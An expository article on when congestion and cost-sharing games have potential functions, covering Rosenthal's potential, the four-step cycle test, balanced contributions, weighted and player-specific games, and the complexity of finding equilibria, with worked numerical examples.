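# When congestion and cost-sharing games admit a potential function: separate paths, shared costs and monotone costs

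## What a potential function is and how to test for one

In a congestion game, each player chooses a set of resources, such as roads, machines or network links, and has a total cost equal to the sum of those resources' costs. In the basic version, a resource's cost depends only on how many players use it. More general versions allow players to differ in size or in how the same delay affects them. In cost-sharing games, the users of a resource divide its cost among themselves by some rule.

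Robert Rosenthal introduced the basic form of congestion game in 1973 and proved that it always has a stable outcome, in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. His proof used a single function of the outcome that falls whenever any one player switches to a better strategy. In 1996 Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley built a general theory around such functions, which they called potentials. Many similar games have no potential, and some of them have no stable outcome either. Whether a game has a potential can depend on the paths open to the players, how costs respond to load, or how a bill is split.

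### Two drivers and two roads

Two drivers each choose road A or road B. Road A takes 2 minutes with one driver and 5 with two. Road B takes 4 minutes with one driver and 6 with two. The drivers are the players, the roads are the resources, and the number of drivers on a road is its load. A strategy is a set of resources that a player may choose, here always a single road. An outcome consists of one strategy for each player. The table gives driver 1's cost and then driver 2's.

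| | Driver 2 on A | Driver 2 on B |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 on A | 5, 5 | 2, 4 |
| Driver 1 on B | 4, 2 | 6, 6 |

Suppose both drivers start on A. Either can switch to B and pay 4 instead of 5. This is an improving move, which is a change of strategy by one player that strictly lowers that player's cost while the others stay put. After one driver switches, the driver on A pays 2 and would pay 6 on B, while the driver on B pays 4 and would pay 5 on A. Neither has an improving move, so the outcome is a pure Nash equilibrium ("pure" because nobody randomises). Swapping the drivers' roads gives another equilibrium.

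UC Santa Barbara's lecture notes *Congestion and Potential Games* show that two drivers choosing between two roads always have an equilibrium, whatever each road costs alone or shared. Suppose there were none. With both drivers on A, one would want to leave, so B alone must be cheaper than A shared. With the drivers apart, the one on B then has no reason to join A, so the one on A must want to join B, and B shared must be cheaper than A alone. But then neither driver wants to leave when both are on B, so that outcome is an equilibrium, contradicting the assumption. A potential function replaces this kind of argument, which becomes unmanageable with more players and roads.

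### Three kinds of potential

Write Cᵢ(s) for player i's total cost in outcome s, and let s′ be an outcome that differs from s only in i's strategy. An exact potential is a function Φ of the outcome for which

Cᵢ(s′) − Cᵢ(s) = Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

for every player i and every such pair of outcomes. The two-road game has one: Φ is 7 when both drivers are on A, 6 when they are apart, and 10 when both are on B. A driver who leaves a shared A goes from 5 to 4 while Φ goes from 7 to 6. A driver who leaves a shared B goes from 6 to 2 while Φ goes from 10 to 6.

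*Decompositions and Potentials for Normal Form Games* (Sandholm, 2009) gives an equivalent description, in which each player's cost is Φ plus a term that depends only on what the others do. For driver 1, that term is −2 when driver 2 is on A and −4 when driver 2 is on B. Driver 1 cannot influence it, so behaves exactly as if minimising Φ. The UC Santa Barbara notes describe a potential game as one of identical interests "in disguise". The shared interest is Φ, which need not match the players' total cost. When one of two drivers on A switches to B, their total time falls from 10 minutes to 6, but Φ falls by only 1, the mover's own saving.

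A weighted potential relaxes the equation to

Cᵢ(s′) − Cᵢ(s) = wᵢ (Φ(s′) − Φ(s)),

where wᵢ is a positive number that belongs to player i and stays the same at every move. Double all of driver 2's costs in the example, and the game no longer has an exact potential. The old Φ still works as a weighted potential, with weights 1 and 2.

A generalized ordinal potential only has to fall at every improving move, by any amount. At a move that leaves the mover's cost unchanged, it may rise, fall or stay the same. Arefizadeh, Nedić and Dasarathy (2024) define it in terms of costs in *On Characterizations of Potential and Ordinal Potential Games*, along with a stricter "ordinal" potential that falls at improving moves and at no other one-player moves. Every exact potential is a weighted potential with all weights equal to 1, and every weighted potential is a generalized ordinal one.

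Any of these is enough to give a finite game an equilibrium. With finitely many outcomes, at least one has the lowest Φ, and no player has an improving move there because such a move would lower Φ further. Improving moves also lead to an equilibrium from any starting point. Each one lowers Φ, so play never returns to an earlier outcome. Since there are finitely many outcomes, play must stop, and it can stop only where nobody has an improving move. The players may move in any order, and they can switch to any better strategy, not necessarily their best one. The proof does not show that they reach an equilibrium quickly. It limits the number of moves only by the number of outcomes, which is already 1,024 for ten drivers with two roads each.

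A game has the finite improvement property if every sequence of improving moves ends. A finite game has this property exactly when it has a generalized ordinal potential. The argument above shows that a potential implies the property. For the converse, suppose that every sequence ends. Then no sequence can visit an outcome twice, because the moves between the two visits could be repeated forever, so its length cannot exceed the number of outcomes. Let Φ(s) be the number of moves in the longest sequence of improving moves that starts at s. If a player improves from s to s′, adding that move to the front of any sequence from s′ gives a sequence from s that is one move longer. So Φ(s) is at least Φ(s′) + 1, which means that Φ falls with every improving move and is a generalized ordinal potential.

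Matching pennies has no potential function. Two players each show heads or tails, and the loser pays 1 to the winner. Player 1 wins if the coins match, and player 2 wins if they differ. If both show heads, player 2 gains by switching to tails. Player 1 then gains by switching to tails, player 2 by switching back to heads, and player 1 by switching back to heads, which restores the starting outcome. A potential would have to fall at each of these four moves and still end at its original value, which is impossible. Such an improvement cycle rules out every kind of potential, since all of them fall at improving moves. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) separates any finite game into a part with a potential, a "harmonic" part and a part that doesn't affect anyone's choices. Potential games are those with no harmonic part. Matching pennies is a harmonic game, so it has no potential part.

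### The four-step test

Monderer and Shapley's test for exact potentials, which Sandholm restates, uses cycles of four moves by two players, i and j, while everyone else's strategies stay fixed. Player i changes strategy, then j does, then i changes back, then j changes back. An exact potential exists if and only if the four changes in the mover's own cost sum to zero for every pair of players, every two strategies of each, and every choice of strategies by the others. The test includes moves that don't improve the mover's cost, because a game with no improvement cycles may still lack an exact potential.

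If both drivers start on A, the sum for the two-road game is −1 + 4 − 4 + 1 = 0, so the game passes the test. If we double driver 2's costs, the sum becomes −1 + 8 − 4 + 2 = 5, and the game fails. It passes again if we divide each player's costs by that player's weight, which is how one tests for a weighted potential with given weights. The sum for matching pennies is −8, so that game also fails.

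The sum must vanish if an exact potential exists, because the four changes are then changes in Φ around a closed loop. The converse is less obvious, but Sen (2018), in *Potential games, path independence and Poisson's binomial distribution*, offers a convenient way to see it. Each player starts at a chosen "zero" strategy. The players then switch one at a time to their strategies in some other outcome, and the movers' changes are added up. Sen proves that the game has an exact potential if and only if the total for each outcome is the same for every order of switching. The total is then itself the potential, because when player i switches last, the final term is exactly i's own change.

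If the sum around every four-step cycle is zero, the total along a route is the same whatever order the players move in. Swapping two players who are adjacent in the order changes the route only at those two steps, and the old and new steps together form a four-step cycle. Since the sum around that cycle is zero, the swap leaves the total unchanged. Repeated swaps of this kind can turn any order into any other.

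Sen's example uses payoffs rather than costs. Three firms choose whole numbers of units to sell, at most 1, 1 and 2 respectively, at a price of 6 minus the total sold. Suppose that, starting from no sales, firm 1 moves to selling one unit and firm 3 to selling two. If firm 1 moves first, it gains 5 and firm 3 then gains 6. If firm 3 moves first, it gains 8 and firm 1 then gains 3. The gains add up to 11 in either order. The game has 12 outcomes and 15 four-step cycles, but Sen's method needs only nine equations to determine whether it has a potential function.

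### Balanced contributions

Even the efficient versions of this test take a lot of work when a game has many players. Congestion games allow a shortcut because a player's cost is a sum over resources, so the four-step total is also a sum over resources.

Look at a single resource while i and j go through their four steps. If i uses it in both of its strategies, or in neither, then j joins and leaves (if at all) in the same company, and the two changes cancel. The same holds with the players exchanged. What remains are the resources that i uses in exactly one of its two strategies and j in exactly one of its own. Let T be the set of other users there, write T+i for T with i added, and let cᵢ(S) be what i pays on the resource when S is the set of users. Suppose i and j both start off the resource. Player i arrives and pays cᵢ(T+i), and j arrives and pays cⱼ(T+i+j). Then i leaves and saves cᵢ(T+i+j),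 and j leaves and saves cⱼ(T+j). These four terms cancel exactly when

cᵢ(T+i+j) − cᵢ(T+i) = cⱼ(T+i+j) − cⱼ(T+j).

Under this condition, called balanced contributions, the arrival of j changes i's cost by as much as the arrival of i changes j's cost. If one of the players starts on the resource instead, the same difference appears, possibly with its sign reversed. So when the condition holds on every resource, for every pair of players and every set T of other users, all four-step sums are zero and the game has an exact potential.

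The name comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how a group should divide what it earns or owes together. Casajus and Huettner (2017), in *Resolution of Solutions and the Multilinear Extension of Cooperative Games*, trace the condition to Roger Myerson's 1980 work and list it as equivalent to path independence and to the existence of a potential for the sharing rule. Under the definition used by Abe and Nakada (2021) in *Potentials and Solutions of Cooperative Games*, a sharing rule has a potential if every member's share equals the change in a single function P of the group when that member leaves.

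On a single resource, that function is easy to build. If the users arrive one at a time, it is the sum of each user's cost at the moment of arrival. Suppose three drivers would need 1, 2 and 3 minutes on an empty road. Drivers 1 and 2 delay each other by 4 minutes, drivers 2 and 3 delay each other by 5, and drivers 1 and 3 do not affect each other. If they arrive in the order 1, 2, 3, their costs on arrival are 1, 6 and 8. In the order 3, 2, 1, they are 3, 7 and 5. The sum is 15 either way. In general, if the users in T are already present, swapping the next two arrivals i and j replaces cᵢ(T+i) + cⱼ(T+i+j) with cⱼ(T+j) + cᵢ(T+i+j), and balanced contributions make these equal.

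Now let Φ be the sum of these totals over all resources. Since the order doesn't matter, we can put any player i last on every resource it uses. When i leaves a resource, that resource's total falls by what i was paying there, and when i joins one, that resource's total rises by what i now pays. The change in Φ therefore equals the change in i's cost. *Sharing Non-Anonymous Costs of Multiple Resources Optimally* (2014) uses the same construction for resources whose cost depends on exactly who uses them, with costs shared by the Shapley value. This rule charges each user the average cost its arrival adds, taken over all orders of arrival.

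If only the number of users matters, the balance condition always holds, because both sides equal the same difference between two values of one cost function. Adding up each user's cost on arrival then gives Rosenthal's potential, which on the shared road A is 2 + 5 = 7, the value used earlier. Matching pennies violates the condition. It has two resources, heads and tails, and on each of them player 1's cost falls by 2 when player 2 arrives, while player 2's cost rises by 2 when player 1 arrives.

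For games with continuous choices and smooth costs on a convex set, Arefizadeh and colleagues show that an exact potential exists if and only if, for every pair of players i and j, the mixed second derivative of i's cost with respect to i's and j's choices equals that of j's cost. *Non-Potential Congestion Games with a Continuum of Players* (2026) proves a similar symmetry test for games with infinitely many small players.

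Balanced contributions guarantee an exact potential, but they are not always necessary, since imbalances on two resources can cancel. Suppose two drivers again choose between roads A and B, and each road costs nothing to a driver who has it alone. When they share A, driver 1 pays 2 and driver 2 pays 1. When they share B, the amounts are reversed. Neither road is balanced, but the four-step sum starting with both drivers on A is −2 + 2 − 1 + 1 = 0, so the game has an exact potential.

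Such cancellation requires that the two drivers meet on both roads. If each can also stay at home, the cycle in which both switch between home and road A involves no other shared resource. Its sum is the imbalance on A, so the game no longer has an exact potential. More generally, the condition is necessary for i, j and T on a given resource whenever the players' strategies allow a four-step cycle in which i and j both switch on and off that resource, T is the set of its other users, and on every other resource at least one of i and j stays on or stays off throughout. A game with few strategies may contain no such cycle, and then an imbalance need not rule out an exact potential.

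### Equilibria without a potential, and moves between equally good strategies

Every game with a potential has an equilibrium, but a game can have an equilibrium without having a potential. An equilibrium restricts only the moves away from one outcome, while a potential restricts the moves at every outcome. Matching pennies with a third option, staying out, is an example. If both players stay out, neither pays anything. If only one stays out, both pay 2. Both staying out is an equilibrium, because a player who joins in alone goes from paying 0 to paying 2. The original improvement cycle is still there, so the game has no potential of any kind. Players who start inside the cycle never leave it by improving moves, since staying out would cost them 2 and showing a coin costs at most 1.

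The UC Santa Barbara notes include a milder case, a two-player game with two strategies each. Player 1 picks the row, and in terms of payoffs the outcomes are (1, 1) at top left, (3, 0) at top right, (0, 0) at bottom left and (0, 1) at bottom right. Top left is an equilibrium. Going counterclockwise from there, the gains to the player who moves are −1, 1, 3 and 1, which sum to 4, so there is no exact potential. Each player's own gains sum to 2, so no positive weights can make the total zero. But the improving moves never form a cycle. The longest sequence runs from bottom left through bottom right and top right to top left, and the number of moves remaining is a generalized ordinal potential.

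Finding an equilibrium in one game is therefore weak evidence of a potential. The link is stronger for a cost-sharing rule that has to guarantee an equilibrium in every game. In *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria*, Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman (2014) fix the cost or revenue that each set of users generates on a resource and consider rules for dividing it, with each player's total the sum of its shares. They prove that a rule can guarantee an equilibrium for all possible sets of resources and strategies only if the resulting games have a potential, in general a weighted one. They call this surprising because potential games are a relatively small part of the games that have an equilibrium.

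Even the finite improvement property does not cover players who move without gaining. *Priority Coordination Games* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) studies agents, such as vehicles at a junction without signals, that each announce a priority level and then go in decreasing order of level. The smallest case has two agents, 0 and 1, and two levels, low and high. Agent 0 goes first on a tie. An agent's cost is 1 if it has to wait and 0 otherwise.

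When both levels are low, agent 1 waits and can reduce its cost by 1 by going high. Agent 0 then waits and can do the same. Agent 1 now waits at either level, so returning to low doesn't change its cost, and agent 0 can then return to low with no change in its own cost. These four moves bring play back to its start with cost changes of −1, −1, 0 and 0, so neither an exact nor a weighted potential exists. Strict improvements still always end, because lowering one's level never reduces one's cost. Every improving move therefore raises the sum of the levels, and there can be at most two such moves in a row. Minus the sum of the levels is thus a generalized ordinal potential.

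It puts no constraint on the two moves that leave the mover's cost unchanged, so the potential can rise on those moves and play can return to where it started. This cycle could not occur under an exact or weighted potential, because a move that leaves the mover's cost unchanged also leaves the potential unchanged, so nothing could offset the two earlier falls. Lin and colleagues conclude that agents who always play a best response settle down if they move only when they strictly gain, but may otherwise cycle.

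The free moves also mean that a small charge can eliminate the equilibria. Suppose the high level carries a small charge between 0 and 1. An agent still benefits from going high if that lets it avoid waiting, but going back to low is now a strict improvement too. The loop becomes an improvement cycle, and Lin and colleagues show that no pure equilibrium remains. A game with an exact potential would still have one under the same charge, because adding each player's charge to Φ gives an exact potential for the new game.

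## Identical drivers on shared roads

Rosenthal published his equilibrium theorem in *A class of games possessing pure-strategy Nash equilibria* (1973). It covers the basic congestion game, in which each of the k users of resource r incurs the same cost, cᵣ(k). Players may have different permitted sets of resources, as when drivers have different destinations. A companion paper, *The Network Equilibrium Problem in Integers* (Rosenthal, 1973), gives the version for road networks, in which each player's permitted sets are the routes from their origin to their destination.

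### Rosenthal's potential

For each road, add the cost per driver with one user, with two users, and so on up to the current number of users. Then add these sums over all roads. If nᵣ players use resource r in outcome s, this gives

Φ(s) = Σᵣ [cᵣ(1) + cᵣ(2) + … + cᵣ(nᵣ)].

When player i leaves a resource r, its sum in Φ loses the last term, cᵣ(nᵣ), which was i's cost there. When i joins a resource r, its sum gains the term cᵣ(nᵣ + 1), which is i's cost there after the move. No other terms change, so Φ changes by exactly the change in i's total cost and is therefore an exact potential.

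Suppose three drivers each choose road A or road B. On road A, each driver's cost is 1, 4 or 9 when one, two or three drivers use it. On road B, the cost is 5, 2 or 6, so it is lowest with two drivers.

| Drivers on A | Drivers on B | Each pays on A | Each pays on B | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 9 | – | 1 + 4 + 9 = 14 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 + 4 + 5 = 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 + 5 + 2 = 8 |
| 0 | 3 | – | 6 | 5 + 2 + 6 = 13 |

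If all three drivers start on A, one can switch to B and cut their cost from 9 to 5, which lowers Φ by 4. One of the two left on A can then switch too, cutting their cost from 4 to 2 and lowering Φ by 2. If all three start on B, one can switch to A and cut their cost from 6 to 1, which lowers Φ by 5. In both cases, play stops with one driver on A and two on B. Switching would then raise the cost of the driver on A from 1 to 6, and that of either driver on B from 2 to 4. This is the only stable split, though any of the three drivers may be the one on A.

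The calculation is the same when routes overlap. *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria* (Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar, 2004) gives an example in which three drivers can travel from S to T through X, through Y, or through X and then Y.

| Road | One driver | Two drivers | Three drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| S to X | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| X to T | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| S to Y | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Y to T | 1 | 5 | 6 |
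| X to Y | 1 | 2 | 8 |

Suppose driver 1 goes through both X and Y, driver 2 through X only, and driver 3 through Y only. Their costs are 9, 5 and 9, and Φ is 18. Driver 3 can switch to the route through X at a cost of 8, which lowers Φ to 17. The switch also raises driver 2's cost from 5 to 8 and lowers driver 1's from 9 to 7, but Φ changes only by the change in driver 3's own cost, a drop of 1. Driver 1 can then lower their cost from 7 to 5 by going through Y only, which lowers Φ to 15 and leaves no driver able to improve by switching.

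### Which assumptions the proof needs

The proof never compares a resource's cost at one load with its cost at another. Rosenthal's network paper assumes that costs are nonnegative and never fall as traffic grows, but Rosenthal notes after the proof that it uses neither assumption. The theorem therefore also covers costs that fall as users join, as when users split a fixed bill equally. *A Smoothed FPTAS for Equilibria in Congestion Games* (2023) treats rising costs and falling cost-sharing costs in one model, with the same potential for both. The permitted sets can also overlap in any way and don't have to be paths.

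The proof requires that when a player leaves a resource, the term removed from the sum equals the cost that player had there. This holds because all users of a resource have the same cost, which depends only on the number of users. If trucks add more to the load than cars, the number of vehicles no longer determines the cost, and this argument fails.

Each player must also control a single unit of traffic. In Rosenthal's counterexample, a driver travels from A to B, while a dispatcher sends two cabs from A to C and wants to minimise their total cost. Each vehicle can go directly or through the other player's destination. The road from A to B costs each vehicle 2x + 3 when x vehicles use it, and the road from B to C costs each 4x. The road from A to C costs each vehicle 0, 6 or 7 when one, two or three vehicles use it, and the road from C to B is free.

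Suppose the driver goes directly and the dispatcher sends one cab directly and the other through C. The driver can cut the cost from 7 to 6 by going through C. The dispatcher can then cut the cabs' total from 15 to 14 by sending both directly. Returning to the direct road now cuts the driver's cost from 7 to 5, and splitting the cabs again cuts their total from 12 to 11. This completes an improvement cycle, and the game has no pure equilibrium, even though no road's cost falls as traffic grows. Rosenthal's sum changes by the same amount as the cost of the vehicle that moves, but the dispatcher minimizes the total cost of both cabs. In the last move, the rerouted cab's cost rises from 6 to 11, but the total still falls because the other cab's cost drops from 6 to 0.

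Rosenthal wrote the network paper partly in response to models that treated traffic as a continuous flow. Those models minimise an integral of each road's cost, whereas Rosenthal's potential uses a sum, and the two can give very different answers. Suppose six drivers each add one unit of traffic. Each can take a private road, which costs 40x² when it carries x units, or a common road, which costs 7 plus its total traffic. If drivers could split their traffic, each would send half a unit each way, so the common road would carry three units and every road would cost 10. Since they can't, all six take the common road at a cost of 13, because a private road would cost 40.

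An equilibrium need not have the lowest potential. In another of Rosenthal's examples, two drivers choose between roads P and Q. Either road costs a driver 1 if used alone, or 4 each if both drivers use it. Driver 2 must also pay 1 for a connecting road after using Q. If driver 1 takes P and driver 2 takes Q, they pay 1 and 2, and Φ is 3. If they swap roads, both pay 1 and Φ is 2. Both outcomes are equilibria, because a driver who switched alone would join the other on the same road and pay at least 4.

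### Every exact potential game is a congestion game

Monderer and Shapley proved a converse to Rosenthal's theorem, showing that every finite game with an exact potential can be written as a congestion game of Rosenthal's type with the same costs in every outcome. *Congestion Games and Potentials Reconsidered* (Voorneveld, Borm and colleagues, 1999) gives an easier proof.

The resources are artificial. They are constructed from the fact that in an exact potential game each player's cost is Φ(s) plus a term Dᵢ that depends only on the other players' choices. *Congestion models and weighted Bayesian potential games* describes this as the sum of a coordination game, in which all players have the same cost, and a dummy game, in which no player can affect their own cost. Each of these two games has its own set of resources.

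For the coordination game, we create one resource for every outcome. A player's strategy contains the resources for all outcomes in which that player uses that strategy. In outcome s, all n players therefore use the resource for s. For any other outcome t, at least one player's strategy in s differs from their strategy in t, so that player does not use the resource for t. The resource for each outcome t costs each user Φ(t) when all n players use it, and nothing otherwise. Each player's total cost in s is therefore Φ(s).

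For the dummy game, there is one resource for each player i and each combination of strategies that the others could play. Player i always uses it. Any other player uses it only when their strategy differs from their part of that combination. If the others play that combination, i is alone on the resource and pays Dᵢ. Otherwise the resource has at least two users and costs them nothing.

In the earlier example, two roads are free to a lone driver, but sharing A costs driver 1 two units and driver 2 one, and sharing B costs them one and two. Users of the same road pay different amounts, so this is not a Rosenthal game as it stands. It has an exact potential Φ, which is 2 when they share either road, 1 when driver 1 is on A and driver 2 on B, and 0 when they are the other way round. Subtracting Φ from the actual costs leaves −1 for driver 1 whenever driver 2 is on B, and −1 for driver 2 whenever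 driver 1 is on A. The game can therefore be rewritten as a Rosenthal game with five resources. Three of them charge 2, 2 and 1 to each of two joint users, and the other two refund 1 to a lone user. For example, when both drivers are on B, driver 1 pays 2 − 1 = 1 and driver 2 pays 2, which matches the original costs.

The construction can be very large, with 6,144 resources for ten drivers with two roads each. It also uses arbitrary sets of resources, but *Representation of Finite Games as Network Congestion Games* shows that routes through a network are enough. So a finite game has an exact potential if and only if it can be written as a network congestion game with identical players.

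If costs may be negative, requiring them never to fall as load rises would not exclude any of these games. Adding a large constant to Φ and subtracting it from every Dᵢ leaves each player's total cost unchanged. Each resource for an outcome then costs zero until everyone uses it, when it costs a positive amount. Each resource for the dummy game costs a negative amount with one user and zero with more.

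The converse applies only to games with exact potentials. Fabrikant and colleagues describe a game in which people choose between two parties. Each pair has a weight, positive for friends and negative for enemies, and a person is happy if their total weight with people in the same party exceeds their total weight with people in the other. A person who becomes happy by switching increases the total weight within parties, so improving moves always end. But suppose the only players are Ann, Bob and Carl, and Ann cares more about Carl than about Bob, while Bob cares more about Ann than about Carl. Bob's choice never affects whether Ann is happy, but Ann's choice determines whether Bob is. Because these effects are unequal, the game has no exact potential and cannot be written as a Rosenthal game.

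### What monotone costs make easier

Monotone costs can make an equilibrium easier to find, though one exists without them. Suppose each driver can choose any single road and costs never fall with load. If drivers enter one at a time, each taking the road with the lowest cost at that moment, the result is an equilibrium. Later arrivals on other roads cannot lower the costs of those roads, and a later arrival on the same road chose it because no other road had a lower cost. Bilò, Fanelli and colleagues (2025), in *Minimizing Rosenthal's Potential in Monotone Congestion Games*, also prove that all equilibria of such a game have the same potential, so this procedure finds the minimum.

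In the three-driver example, letting drivers choose the lower-cost road one at a time does not produce an equilibrium. The first driver takes A at a cost of 1, the second takes A at 4 rather than B at 5, and the third takes B at 5 rather than A at 9. A second driver on B would have a cost of 2, so both drivers on A now want to switch.

When all drivers share an origin and destination, Fabrikant and colleagues find the minimum with a different method. They replace each road with n parallel copies, each with room for one driver, at costs c(1), c(2), ..., c(n). They then find the cheapest way to send n units through the new network, a standard problem with fast algorithms. If costs never fall as drivers are added, the cheapest solution can fill each road's copies in order, so its total cost equals Φ. For the network from S to T, this gives 15, with two drivers going through X and one through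 Y. The method can fail if costs fall. With road B's costs of 5, 2 and 6, it would send a lone driver through the copy that costs 2, although the driver's actual cost would be 5.

Bilò and colleagues determine more generally when an efficient algorithm can find the minimum of Φ. They classify games by the largest number of resources in a strategy and by whether all players choose from the same strategies. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. If a problem is NP-hard, no efficient algorithm solves it unless P = NP.

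| Costs as load rises | Players' strategies | One resource | Up to two | Up to three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never fall | Same | Efficient | Efficient | NP-hard |
| Never fall | Different | Efficient | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Never rise | Same | Efficient | Efficient | Efficient for any fixed limit |
| Never rise | Different | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

Minimizing Φ is hard when costs rise with use because it can require deciding whether players can avoid each other. Suppose q workers each need one machine and one assistant, there are q of each, and each worker can use only certain pairs. The cost of using a machine or assistant equals its number of users. Then Φ is at least 2q, and it equals 2q only if nobody shares anything. Finding the minimum would therefore determine whether all the workers can be assigned without sharing, which is a well-known NP-complete problem.

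If a resource's cost never rises with its number of users and all players have the same available strategies, some outcome in which they all choose the same strategy minimizes the potential Φ. Suppose that, from any outcome, everyone switches to the strategy of a player picked at random. If k of the n players now use a resource, everyone ends up on it with probability k/n, so its expected contribution to Φ after the switch is k times the average of its first n costs. Its current contribution is k times the average of its first k costs, which is at least as large because costs never rise. At least one of these switches therefore leaves Φ no higher than before, so the minimum can be found by comparing only the outcomes in which everyone chooses the same strategy.

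This argument fails when the players have different sets of strategies, and minimising Φ becomes hard even if each player chooses between two single resources. Suppose the resources are junctions, and each player is assigned a street and must choose the junction at one of its ends. A junction costs a player 1 if no one else chooses it, and nothing if several players do. Φ is then the number of junctions in use, so minimising it means finding the smallest set of junctions that includes at least one end of every street. This is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard.

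When finding the minimum potential exactly is hard, an algorithm may still get close to it. For rising costs that are polynomials with nonnegative coefficients, Bilò and colleagues can guarantee a potential within a fixed factor of the minimum. The factor can be made arbitrarily close to 1.5 for linear costs, about 2.8 for quadratic costs and 6.75 for cubic costs. They replace each road's cost at load k with the average of its costs at loads 1 to k. The players' total cost in the new game equals Φ in the old one, so they can use an existing algorithm for minimising total cost. Unless P = NP, these factors are the best possible, and no fixed factor is achievable for arbitrary rising costs. For costs that never rise, when each strategy is a single resource, the best factor is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is about 2.9 for ten players.

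### How long improvement can take

An equilibrium need not minimize Φ, but finding one can still be hard. Fabrikant and colleagues prove that it is PLS-complete for congestion games in general, and for network games in which drivers have different origins and destinations. PLS is the class of problems where the goal is to find a solution that no small change can improve, and where one can efficiently check for an improving change. A PLS-complete problem is as hard as any in the class, and researchers know of no efficient algorithm for one.

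In their simplest construction, people choose between two rooms, and certain groups of three each have a penalty, which every member incurs if all three are in the same room. This becomes a congestion game if each group has one resource for each room, which costs each user nothing when there are one or two users and the full penalty when there are three. A person who chooses a room uses that room's resource for each group they belong to. The potential is the sum of the penalties of all groups that are together in one room, counting each penalty once. An equilibrium is an arrangement in which no single person can lower this sum by changing rooms, and finding one was already known to be PLS-complete.

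A penalty written in only a few digits can be very large, so Φ can start very high and fall by small amounts. Fabrikant and colleagues show that some games have starting points from which even the shortest sequence of improving moves to an equilibrium is exponentially long. All costs in these games are nondecreasing, so monotone costs do not ensure that improvement ends quickly.

Improvement ends quickly when costs are small whole numbers. Each improving move then lowers the potential Φ by at least 1, so the number of moves cannot exceed the difference between the highest and lowest values of Φ. When each strategy is a single road, a similar bound holds however large the costs are. With n drivers and m roads, there are at most nm different costs, and each can be replaced with its rank from lowest to highest. An improving move still lowers the mover's cost, because it exchanges one road's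 cost for a smaller one. The potential of the new game is at most n × nm, so improvement ends within n²m moves, whether costs rise, fall or do neither as more drivers use a road. This argument does not extend to longer routes, because drivers then compare sums of costs, and replacing costs with ranks can change which sum is smaller.

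## Players with separate routes or unavoidable roads

In a weighted congestion game, players have sizes, and costs depend on the total size of the players using a resource. In a game with player-specific costs, the same load can cost one player more than another. Rosenthal's proof covers neither kind of game, and games of either kind can lack a potential. For a model with infinitely many small players, *Non-Potential Congestion Games with a Continuum of Players* proves that a potential exists only if everyone contributes equally to congestion. A finite game between unequal players can still have a potential if their routes are separate enough, though only the parts that players can avoid need to be separate.

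### Necessary and optional roads

A resource is necessary for a player if all of the player's strategies contain it, and optional if only some do. For a driver who lives at the end of a lane, the lane is necessary, while two alternative bridges into town are optional. The same road can be necessary for one driver and optional for another.

A game has an exact potential if no resource is optional for more than one player and each player's total cost is the sum of its costs on the resources it uses. This follows directly from the definitions, and it holds even if those costs rise or fall with load, depend on exactly who is present, or differ between users of the same resource.

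Player i is always present on its necessary resources, so its cost there depends only on what the others choose. On an optional resource, the only other users are players for whom that resource is necessary, and they are there in every outcome. Player i's cost on it is therefore a fixed number. Write fᵢ(sᵢ) for the sum of these numbers over the optional resources in i's strategy sᵢ, and Dᵢ for i's total cost on its necessary resources. Then

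Cᵢ(s) = fᵢ(sᵢ) + Dᵢ,

where Dᵢ does not depend on sᵢ. When i changes strategy, i's cost changes by exactly the change in fᵢ. The sum Φ(s) = f₁(s₁) + … + fₙ(sₙ) changes by the same amount, so it is an exact potential.

In such a game, players still affect each other's costs, but the strategy with the lowest fᵢ is best for player i whatever the others do. Once each player has switched to such a strategy, nobody has a reason to switch again.

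For example, suppose a car of size 1 and a truck of size 2 use roads on which each user pays the square of the load. The car chooses between roads A and B. The truck must take A and then either C or a detour over D and E. A is the only road both can use. Here Φ is the car's total cost plus the truck's cost after leaving A.

| Car's route | Truck's route | Car's cost | Truck's cost | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
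| A | A, C | 9 | 9 + 4 = 13 | 9 + 4 = 13 |
| A | A, D, E | 9 | 9 + 8 = 17 | 9 + 8 = 17 |
| B | A, C | 1 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| B | A, D, E | 1 | 4 + 8 = 12 | 1 + 8 = 9 |

When the car moves from A to B, its cost and Φ both fall by 8, while the truck's cost falls by 5. Contributions on A are not balanced, because the truck raises the car's cost by 8 and the car raises the truck's by 5. This imbalance does not matter as long as the truck cannot leave A, because then no four-step cycle has both vehicles joining and leaving A.

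Now suppose a new road F lets the truck avoid A, again at a cost equal to the load squared. Both vehicles start on A, and the truck's later choice stays fixed. The car switches to B, the truck switches to F, the car returns to A, and then the truck returns to A. These moves change the mover's cost by −8, 0, 0 and 5, respectively. The changes sum to −3 rather than 0, so the game no longer has an exact potential.

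An exact potential does not require the optional roads to be completely separate. On any resource, contributions have to balance only between players for whom it is optional, and the contributions of identical players always balance. So if all cars are identical and all trucks are identical, an exact potential exists as long as no road is optional for both a car and a truck, regardless of how many vehicles of the same type share an optional road. If a road is optional for cars but some trucks must use it, those trucks add only a fixed load.

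The argument depends on adding road costs. If a driver cared only about the most expensive road on the route, a costly unavoidable road could reduce or eliminate the effect of a change elsewhere on the route. An improving move would still have to lower the highest cost among the driver's optional roads, so the sum of these highest costs over all drivers would be a generalized ordinal potential, but not necessarily an exact one.

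### Separate unavoidable roads are not enough

Giving players separate necessary roads does not guarantee a potential. Suppose we start with any game without an equilibrium, such as one of the known games between two players of sizes 1 and 2, and add a private road that each player must use. This raises each player's cost by a constant in every outcome, so their preferences between strategies do not change. The game still has no equilibrium and no potential of any kind. In matching pennies, for instance, an entry fee of 3 for each player would change the winner's cost from −1 to 2 and the loser's from 1 to 4, but the players would follow the same improvement cycle.

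Milchtaich (2015), in *Network Topology and Equilibrium Existence in Weighted Network Congestion Games*, calls two games similar if the difference between each player's costs in them depends only on the other players' choices. Similar games have the same improving moves and equilibria. Any congestion game with additive costs is similar to the game in which players bear no cost on their unavoidable roads but still count towards the load there. A player's unavoidable roads therefore affect behaviour only through the fixed load that the player adds to them, which matters to players for whom those roads are optional.

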